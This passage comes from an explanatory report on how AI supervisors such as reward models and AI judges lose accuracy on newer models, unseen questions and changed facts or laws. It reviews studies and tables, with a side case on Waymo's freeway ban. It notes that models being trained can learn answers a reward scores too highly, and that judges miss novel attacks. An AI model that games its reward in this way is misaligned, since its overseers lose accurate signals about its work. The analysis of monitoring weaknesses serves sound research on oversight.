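Overall accuracy falls by about ten points from the top row to the bottom, which an operator might accept. But per 10,000 verdicts, errors on novel cases rise from 80 to 1,200, while errors on familiar ones fall from 490 to 350. Once novel cases exceed about 11% of the total, they account for most of the errors. If people use the supervisor mainly to catch new kinds of attack, overall accuracy mostly reflects its performance on familiar cases, which matter less to them.

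Testers usually see the situation in the top row, where 2% of cases are novel. Overall accuracy would then be 95.1% if the supervisor got every novel case right and 93.1% if it got every one wrong, so the overall figure barely reflects performance on novel cases. Scoring those cases separately has limited value, because a test of 500 cases contains only about ten of them. A supervisor that is right on 60% of novel cases has roughly a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight of the ten right, which would make it look fairly good.

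The fixed 60% is optimistic when people are attacking the supervisor, because they will send more of whatever gets through. The figure would matter less if the supervisor could recognise novel cases and pass them to a person.

### Accuracy on the line

Experimental results have been more encouraging than the theorems. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. The tasks included recognising everyday objects in photographs, classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals. The two accuracies were strongly correlated, regardless of the models' architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training, and the relationship was more precise than existing theory would predict. If this carries over to supervisors, the one with the best validation score will probably also do best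 on new cases.

Accuracy on old cases can help rank supervisors on new ones, but it doesn't show how accurate they will be. Three supervisors that score 80%, 90% and 95% on old cases and 50%, 60% and 65% on new ones would lie exactly on a line, even though each dropped 30 points. Researchers still need labelled new cases, or a substitute for them, to find how high the line is. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes predicting accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled cases, because agreement rates also tend to follow a line. This is risky for AI judges that share a training cutoff, since they would all have approved HAWK in September.

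The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of images and for classifying tissue samples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even reverse, so that models with better scores on old data do worse on new data. Noisy data combined with nuisance features (details irrelevant to the right answer) can be enough to cause this. A plausible explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant details to fit mislabelled examples, and those details may follow different patterns in the new data. Reward models seem vulnerable to this problem because people often disagree about which of two responses is better, and responses contain many details, such as length and formatting, that a model can rely on.

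How methods rank can also depend on what has changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) examined published benchmarks. They also trained agents in small grid worlds, then altered one part of the setting at a time, such as the rewards or the effects of the agents' actions. No method did best under every change. They conclude that anyone claiming a method is robust should name the changes it was tested against.

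Miller and colleagues' tasks leave out concept shift too. A photograph of a fox taken with a new camera still shows a fox.

### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis don't supervise other AI systems, but they have an unusually large public record, and they recently failed in a situation for which that record provides little evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless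 cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

The 82% figure is well supported. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of an earlier period, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers normally report to the police. These numbers are worth taking seriously for anyone choosing between a Waymo and an average driver for a trip across Phoenix.

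These injury-crash figures have much less bearing on a closed freeway. The human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways, and Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips only in November 2025. Injury crashes are also the wrong measure because counting them would leave out the Burlingame incident, which the company says caused no collision or injury, even though construction workers could have been in the way.

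Road closures are also too rare to affect the total. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000 passed through a closure, or about 27,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles. If its cars caused injury crashes there at ten times the human rate, we would expect one such crash, and the overall figure would still be 82%.

The average also covers a wide range of results on ordinary streets. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual real-world cases. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua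 that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which means many of the recorded miles may come from a system that no longer exists.

By November, freeway closures were a known problem for Waymo. In June the company had filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It paused its freeway service, made corrections and brought the service back from late July, but the incursions resumed. Closures differ in their cones, signs, lanes and crews, so handling the spring closures correctly was only limited evidence that the cars would handle the next one.

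The regulator banned Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep running on city streets, rather than relying on their average record. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Another 100 million uneventful miles on city streets would not meet that requirement.

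## How well do reward models and AI judges assess newer models and unseen questions?

Nobody can calculate in advance how much accuracy a supervisor will lose on new cases, but researchers have measured the loss for reward models and AI judges. They tested them on questions they never trained on and on responses from newer models, which differ from those they learned to judge. In most of these experiments, accuracy fell by one to ten percentage points. That is much less than the theoretical worst cases, although most of the experiments used small models.

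### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English data to pick the better of two summaries. They machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

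| Text in translation | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Original texts (prompts) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries (responses) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If a reward model is 80% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 80 of them should be right. LeVine and colleagues sorted the verdicts into ten bands by confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts.

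Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and worsened calibration, while translating the original texts lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model handles unfamiliar questions well, because even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. A reward model that can rank two summaries without a readable original is probably judging how well they are written, and it might miss factual errors in a well-written summary.

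In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, using more changes to represent a larger shift. When they damaged the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they damaged the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. They do not claim that scrambled words resemble any real shift, and it is unclear whether the better summary is still better after heavy scrambling. The pattern is still worrying because a new model's responses will usually be fluent and in a familiar format, more like the slightly damaged text, on which the reward model's confidence was less reliable.

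A more recent paper, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), reports an encouraging result. It describes a reward based on an AI judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the reward once, on answers by four older models, and then froze it. They used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers changed as it learned. Such training often goes wrong because the model learns to give answers that the reward scores too highly. Over 100 training steps, however, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, and a correct answer outscored a wrong one about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that a frozen supervisor can handle another model's answers, but weaker evidence that it can handle a better model's, because Qwen3-1.7B is very small and 100 steps is a short run.

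A new benchmark can make the effect of unfamiliar prompts look larger than it is. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. But the older benchmark has two responses per prompt and the new one mostly has four, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose a reward model rates the correct response above any single wrong one 93% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will rate the correct response above all three wrong ones only about 80% of the time (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). The format alone would then lower its score by 13 points. The new benchmark also has harder tasks, so the 20-point drop is a poor estimate of the effect of unfamiliar prompts.

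Their training experiments are more relevant to new models. They found that a model can turn out significantly worse when the reward model used to train it comes from a different lineage. A developer who moves to a new model family therefore can't simply keep the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

### Training a reward model to expect change

Some researchers have tried to train reward models to handle a shift in the kind of text they judge. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) present DIAL, a method that uses labelled preferences for one kind of text and only unlabelled examples of another. DIAL trains one part of the network to tell the two kinds apart and another to learn the labelled preferences, while adjusting the underlying language model to make the two kinds harder to tell apart. They tested it with a model of 2 billion parameters.

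| Transfer | Standard training | DIAL | Training on labelled target cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (Reddit answers) | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to informal writing (Reddit answers) | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a whole safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long student essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

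For translation, DIAL did as well as training on labelled examples in the new language. For essays, it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method scored slightly higher on the same measure, at 0.562. The essays are the closest of the four to the problem a supervisor faces with better models, because the new essays are longer and more complex than the old ones.

Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound on the error in new cases. It resembles the adaptation bound but has no joint-error term, because they assume that one true scoring function covers both kinds of text. That assumption makes sense for a translated answer, but not for the HAWK change. DIAL also needs unlabelled examples of the new cases, so an operator could use it only after a new model has appeared.

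Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, avoid that requirement by preparing for the worst shift within a chosen distance of the training data. In each batch, their method gives extra weight to the examples the reward model handles worst. A setting called ρ limits how much of the total weight can move between examples, up to a fifth at ρ = 0.2.

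A 2-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 400,000 examples from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested on RewardBench. At the best setting of ρ, the size of shift the training prepares for, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, a gain within the margin of error. At that setting (ρ = 0.2), accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. Preparing for larger shifts reduced average accuracy to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, which is worse than chance. To benefit, an operator would have to guess the size of the coming shift fairly well.

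Smaller changes to training can help too. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, and found that the models also became more robust to other alterations not used in the training.

Letting the supervisor reason in writing may help more, because a supervisor that works through an unfamiliar problem has less need to have seen a similar one. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic, which are models that estimate how likely a solution is to succeed. One outputs a number directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The critic that reasons in writing had a modest advantage on problems like those in its training, but on harder competition problems from AIME 2024, its squared error was less than half the other's.

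### The Shelf Life study

A change of language or writing style is a poor substitute for a more capable model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what happens to an AI judge when the models it judges improve. The study varied questions and responses separately, changing one while holding the other fixed.

The questions came from two sets with known answers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times and fell into two groups. The weak group (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt. The strong group (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B)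 solved 42–50%. The strong models are mostly newer, so the weak group represents the models that exist when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represents those released later.

Singh and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, both from the same model so that the judge could not learn to recognise the better model's style. The judge had to pick the better response, and it scored a point only if it was right with the pair in both orders. Guessing at random each time would succeed 25% of the time.

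The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and none of them trained on its own responses. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect sample verdicts, with explanations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate the correct ones, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to make a correct verdict more probable relative to an incorrect one. A third method combined the two. Each judge trained on either the weak group's or the strong group's responses to the same questions, with 70,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

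Call the judge that trained on the weak group the old judge, and the one that trained on the strong group the new judge. Suppose they have these accuracies, which are invented:

| | Weak group's pairs | Strong group's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 70% | 64% |
| New judge | 69% | 71% |

Singh and colleagues define four measures:

- **FutureProof** is the old judge's accuracy on strong pairs minus its accuracy on weak pairs. Here it is 64 − 70 = −6, so the judge does worse on the later models.
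- **RefreshAdvantage** is the new judge's accuracy minus the old judge's, both on strong pairs: 71 − 64 = +7. This is the gain from retraining.
- **BackCompatibility** is the same subtraction on weak pairs: 69 − 70 = −1. The new judge is slightly worse at the old job.
- **CompatibilityShift** is the new judge's accuracy on weak pairs minus its accuracy on strong pairs: 69 − 71 = −2. It does less well on the older models than on those it trained on.

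The next table gives the actual values for mathematics in percentage points, calculated from the study's raw accuracies on questions the judges had not seen.

| Judge and recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
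| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

In all nine rows, FutureProof is negative and retraining helped, by up to 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6 to Mistral-24B with DPO, but according to their raw accuracies it belongs to Ministral-8B with both methods. On weak pairs, the new judges mostly did about as well as the old ones. Each accuracy was measured on about 2,500 pairs and has a standard error of roughly one point, so the smallest values may be due to chance.

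On MMLU-Pro, FutureProof was again negative in every case, but never below −1.8, and retraining gained at most 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on the field, and that knowledge questions are less affected than long mathematical reasoning.

The old judges were still far better than untrained ones. Before any training, Mistral-24B got 38% of the strong pairs right. The old DPO version got 65% and the new one 70%, so training on weak responses produced about 86% of the improvement that training on strong ones did. The share was over three quarters in eight of the nine rows and about half in the other, Llama-3.1-8B with DPO.

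### Are the newer models' pairs just harder?

FutureProof compares accuracy on two different sets of pairs. If the strong group's pairs are harder to judge, FutureProof will be negative even for a judge that adapts perfectly. Both sets use the same questions, so the questions aren't harder, but a stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. For example, a weak model might add two numbers wrongly in the second line of a proof, while a strong one might overlook a special case near the end.

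The untrained judges' results support this explanation. These judges had not trained specifically on the weak group's responses, yet they also did worse on strong pairs, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. They fell by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the old judges. On this comparison, harder pairs could explain nearly all of FutureProof.

By contrast, most of the new judges did better on strong pairs than on weak ones, although strong pairs are supposed to be harder. Suppose that every judge scores h points lower on strong pairs, and m points lower on the group it did not train on. FutureProof is then −(h + m), and CompatibilityShift is h − m. Their averages over the nine rows are −3.6 and −1.6, which gives h ≈ 1.0 and m ≈ 2.6. By this calculation, most of the 3.6-point fall comes from testing judges on a group they did not train on.

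Neither estimate is reliable. Two of the three untrained judges were barely better than guessing on strong pairs, so they may be a poor guide to what competent judges find difficult. The calculation assumes that the mismatch does equal harm in both directions, and nobody has shown that it does.

RefreshAdvantage compares the old and new judges on the same pairs, so it avoids confusing staleness with difficulty. It averages 4.1 points, and the new judges were 1.1 points worse than the old ones on weak pairs, so they were not simply better judges overall. I would therefore rely on RefreshAdvantage as evidence that these judges go out of date, and treat FutureProof as reflecting both staleness and difficulty.

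### Continuing the old judge's training

A developer can train an old judge a little more on newer responses instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this continual training with the DPO judges on mathematics, giving each judge one extra pass through the strong group's examples.

| Judge | Pairs | Old judge | Old judge after further training | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
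| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training adapts judges in a more balanced way, and that the benefit of starting afresh largely disappears for the two Mistral judges. The accuracies they report do not support the second claim, because the new judges remain about four points ahead on strong pairs in all three cases.

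FutureProof improved for all three judges. For Ministral-8B, however, it rose from −1.6 to −0.4 only because the judge got worse on weak pairs, while its accuracy on strong pairs did not change. An operator who tracked only FutureProof would have counted this as progress.

The result also depends on a setting that controls how far training can move the judge from its starting point. When Singh and colleagues loosened it, the extra training made both Mistral judges worse on strong pairs, with Mistral-24B falling from 65.4% to 62.4%. The new judges had three passes through the strong examples and the continued ones had only one, so training the continued judges for longer might close some of the gap.

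### Questions the judge has not seen

To isolate the effect of new questions, Singh and colleagues tested each judge on fresh responses from the group it had trained on. Half the test used questions the judge had seen in training, and the other half used new questions from the same source. On mathematics, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of about 5 points. Mistral-24B, the most accurate judge, had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%.

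The new questions were not noticeably harder, since untrained judges' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between the two halves. A likely explanation is that the trained judges had partly memorised the answers. A judge that has memorised the answer to a problem can pick the right response without assessing either argument.

If testers reuse training questions and collect only new responses, they may overestimate a judge's accuracy on new questions by five or ten points, even when those questions match the training set in subject and difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy dropped by at most 4.5 points.

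### How far the simulation reaches

Singh and colleagues simulated the passage of time by sorting models by strength, because all the responses already existed when they trained the judges. Some of the difference between the groups is due to model size. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, and its mistakes might be hard to judge regardless of which model came out first.

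The shift was also modest. The best model in the strong group failed half the mathematics problems, and current frontier models are far more capable. The loss may grow as the gap between training and use widens, but two groups of models are too few to tell whether it would grow steadily, level off or speed up. The judges also had only 8 to 24 billion parameters, whereas many operators simply prompt a much larger general model.

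### Do large prompted judges lose less?

A prompted judge still has to find the mistakes of stronger models, even if it ages better because it has no special training on an earlier group of responses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model solved the problems and judged all the models' solutions, one at a time and without a reference answer. None had been fine-tuned as a judge.

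As the solving models got stronger, the judges accepted slightly more of the correct solutions but rejected a much smaller share of the incorrect ones. This can cancel out the benefit of a better model for people who rely on the judge's approvals. For example, if an old model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the judge catches 80% of the errors, 10 wrong answers get through. If a newer model gets only 20 wrong but the judge catches half of them, 10 still get through.

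Larger judges were generally better, but how much better depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judges improved steadily with their own ability to solve the problems. When the responses came from strong solvers, or the problems were very easy or very hard, Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o added little more than Qwen2.5-7B did, so a larger judge may help least with the very responses an operator needs it for.

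Small trained supervisors can also beat large prompted ones on unfamiliar prompts. On RewardBench 2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 84.1%, against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. Gemini led in mathematics with 89.8%, followed by the small reward model with 77.6% and Claude with 74.9%. Malik and colleagues tested these models at a single point in 2025, so the scores don't show how quickly each supervisor goes out of date.

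*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that most specialised judges, including Prometheus 2, are too limited for general use, which favours large general judges when the type of work changes. But this finding is about the range of tasks a judge can handle. To learn whether large prompted judges lose less accuracy as models improve, researchers would need to test them and small trained judges on the same pairs of responses from older and newer models, and compare how much accuracy each loses.

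Prompted judges' performance also varies widely between tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting 541,000 judgments. Some models moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Miller and colleagues' finding that the best model on old data is usually the best on new data may therefore be a poor guide to choosing an AI judge.

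The raw agreement rates also overstated how well the judges did. If 80% of responses are good and a judge approves 80% of them at random, it will agree with the right answers 68% of the time. A judge that agrees 84% of the time is only halfway from 68% to 100%, so its chance-corrected score, called kappa, is 0.5. Correcting for chance lowered the scores of all 21 models by 33 to 41 points. If a new model produces more good responses than the old one, a judge's raw agreement can rise even as it gets worse at finding the bad ones.

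## What does a supervisor do when facts or rules have changed since its training?

Until the end of 2024, German tenants could object to a notice of termination only by signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. Suppose an AI judge trained in 2024 reviews two answers about whether an objection emailed in February 2025 is valid. The judge rejects the answer that it is valid, because that contradicts the rule it learned, and approves the answer that it is invalid. Both verdicts are wrong, although applying the rules it had learned is what scored well in validation.

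The judge was relying on stored knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights without documents or search. If it keeps rejecting someone's correct answer, that person will probably complain, but if it accepts an outdated answer, the mistake may go unnoticed for months. When another model is trained on its verdicts, both kinds of mistake teach that model the old rule.

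One fix is to give the judge the current answer as a reference. This works only if the judge follows the reference over what it learned in training when the two conflict.

### When the reference contradicts the judge's memory

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on questions from SciQ (science), two general-knowledge datasets, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and told the judges to grade against it. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge should then accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

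That was a random swap, which takes an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as one saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table gives results for random swaps on SciQ, and its last two columns split the judges' performance under the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the original answer |
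|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that did not, so its verdicts did not indicate whether an answer matched. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its memory. The small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, accepted 93% of the matching answers and 76% of the original ones, as if agreement with either were enough. Its overall accuracy was only four points higher than without reasoning, but an operator who switched to it would block fewer correct new answers and approve more stale ones.

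Reasoning helped the larger Qwen model much more, raising its accuracy from 49.3% to 85.2%. But the model also accepted the original answer more often with reasoning, about 25% of the time compared with 16% without it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem. They have good evidence for this in models that don't reason before answering. On one of the general-knowledge sets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 lost 30 points under random swaps, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 24. But size helped the reasoning models a lot. On SciQ, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen lost 40 points and the 30-billion-parameter one lost 14. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any dataset. The conclusion is therefore too broad, and it fits current frontier models, which generally reason before answering, less well than it fits GPT-4o.

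Asking an older model to reason first can make the problem worse. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before judging, its loss on SciQ grew from 49 to 66 points. They read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Telling it to rely only on the reference worked better, but still left a loss of 34 points.

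Results for GPT-5.2, a newer model, are less reassuring than GPT-5's. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models on passages that agreed or disagreed with what the models already believed. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages it agreed with, the largest gap of the six. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage was a plausible contradiction. So when the passage and its memory conflicted, GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the wrong one under both instructions.

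Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make worse judges for this reason, but they tested only GPT-4o as a judge, on 50 examples. Its chance-corrected agreement with a person was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o refused to pass an answer that faithfully repeated the advice. Many operators would welcome that refusal. GPT-5's results are more direct evidence about judging, at least where the reference is a short answer. A judge that has to extract the current rule from a long passage has a task closer to GPT-5.2's, and may have more trouble.

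### A false reference is not an update

In their experiment, Lee and colleagues swapped in only false references, and they kept only swaps that all 13 judges considered wrong. A judge that overrules a false reference fails to follow instructions, but a careful human examiner might do the same on finding a misprint in the answer key. Rejecting a true update, however, is just an error. A judge could often overrule false references but rarely reject true updates, because a real update usually makes sense and often comes with a date and an explanation.

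Some of the results suggest that true updates would cause smaller losses. GPT-4o fell to 77.1% on SciQ when the swaps were plausible, instead of 49.8%. Judges also followed the reference more readily on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because they were less confident in those answers. The losses were largest on SciQ, which covers settled science that seldom changes.

This is less comforting for long-standing rules that have changed. A judge may have seen the old German tenancy rule in thousands of documents, so it could have learned the rule as firmly as a fact about volcanoes. Lee and colleagues found that judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, which fits their view that strong associations make the conflict worse. To find out how judges treat true updates, researchers need to test them on facts that really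 changed.

### Claims from before and after training

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to label claims as true, false or "Unknown", and compared results on claims from before 2024 with results on claims from 2025. GPT-4o scored 70.07% on the older claims and 48.74% on the newer ones. The paper's text calls these scores accuracy, but they are macro F1 scores, which give performance on true claims and performance on false claims equal weight, even if one kind is more common. The next table adds GPT-4o's results for all dates on event claims, such as those from news reports and official statements.

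| Claims given to GPT-4o | F1 score | Correlation with the right answers | Answered "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 70.1% | 0.405 | 7.5% |
| From 2025 | 48.7% | −0.022 | 29.0% |
| Events, all dates | 49.0% | −0.001 | 32.2% |

Guessing would produce a correlation of zero. The rise in "Unknown" answers is partly good news, because an operator can send those claims to a person.

However, the two sets of claims differ in more than date. Yang and colleagues took some claims from older public datasets of general knowledge and the rest from fact-checking websites, which mostly cover rumours and current events. The 2025 claims probably include few general-knowledge items. GPT-4o did about as badly on event claims of all dates as on the 2025 claims, so it would have scored lower on a later set with more event claims even if nothing had gone out of date. But it may have done badly on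 event claims because many of them were recent. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

Mixing kinds of claim can raise a score too. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on the whole benchmark, but no more than 58.2% on any of its three tasks. This can happen if one task contains mostly true claims and another mostly false ones, since a model can then raise its overall score by recognising the type of claim. If the older set mixes more kinds of claim, its 70% overstates how well a model tells true claims from false ones of the same kind.

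The dividing dates are also the same for every model, whatever its training cutoff. A vendor's stated cutoff would not have been a reliable guide to where a model's knowledge ends, since *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's measured knowledge ended ten quarters before its stated cutoff.

On the same claims, Llama-3.1-70B lost 22.5 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 8.6, a difference that the type of claim can't easily explain. So the decline is probably real, but 21 points is a poor estimate of how much GPT-4o lost because of its age.

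Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found a change in the opposite direction in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, which collected 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o scored 80.45% on claims published after its cutoff and 72.57% on earlier ones. It declined to classify 43% of all claims, which may have left it with the easier ones. Publication dates are also a weak guide to whether a supervisor needs new knowledge, because a claim published after the cutoff may concern something much older, like a vaccine rumour that returns every winter.

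### Laws that changed after training

Statutory amendments make a cleaner test because they have exact dates and the old and new texts can be compared. The tenant's email comes from *Asking For An Old Friend*, for which Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German laws amended after 1 November 2024. Legal experts removed questions where both versions of the law led to the same result.

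Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. It never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24%, also with no fully correct reasoning, and declined to answer 22 times. Many of the questions are about whether something was lawful or valid, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that always applied the old law would do worse than guessing, because the questions were chosen so that the old law gives the wrong result.

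ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law fully correctly on only 14% of the questions. On at least a quarter of them, then, it reached the right outcome without applying the right version fully correctly. Testers who validate a supervisor by counting right verdicts will give it credit for these lucky verdicts.

These models answered questions rather than judging answers. A judge without a reference answer has to solve much the same problem before it can compare answers, though recognising a good argument may be easier than producing one.

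When Prior and colleagues supplied the text of the law in force on the relevant date, both models got at least 83% of outcomes right, but their reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. Ordinary web search was less reliable. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines why models with search fail to use evidence available to them.

The same study also includes a small test of a judge given true updates. Gemini 3 Flash graded the models' answers against reference answers that explained the amended law. A legal expert independently graded 192 answers, including some on older law. Chance-corrected agreement between the expert and Gemini was 0.82 on the amendment questions and 0.75 overall. Evidently Gemini did not depart from the references as GPT-4o had when given false ones. Gemini may have learned of some of these amendments in training, so the result is encouraging but does not prove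 that judges accept updates they have never seen.

### When the older law still applies

A supervisor that knows the new law can make the reverse mistake and apply it to events that the old law still governs. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, so a court in 2023 may have to judge a guarantee from 2016 under a statute that has since been repealed. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, well before the tested models' training ended.

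The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions they thought applied. They got credit only for naming both the right provision and the right version, and lost credit for citing irrelevant provisions. All nine models scored above 0.70 where the new law applied and below 0.25 where the old law did. For the last column, the prompt included a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively, but it didn't specify which version to choose.

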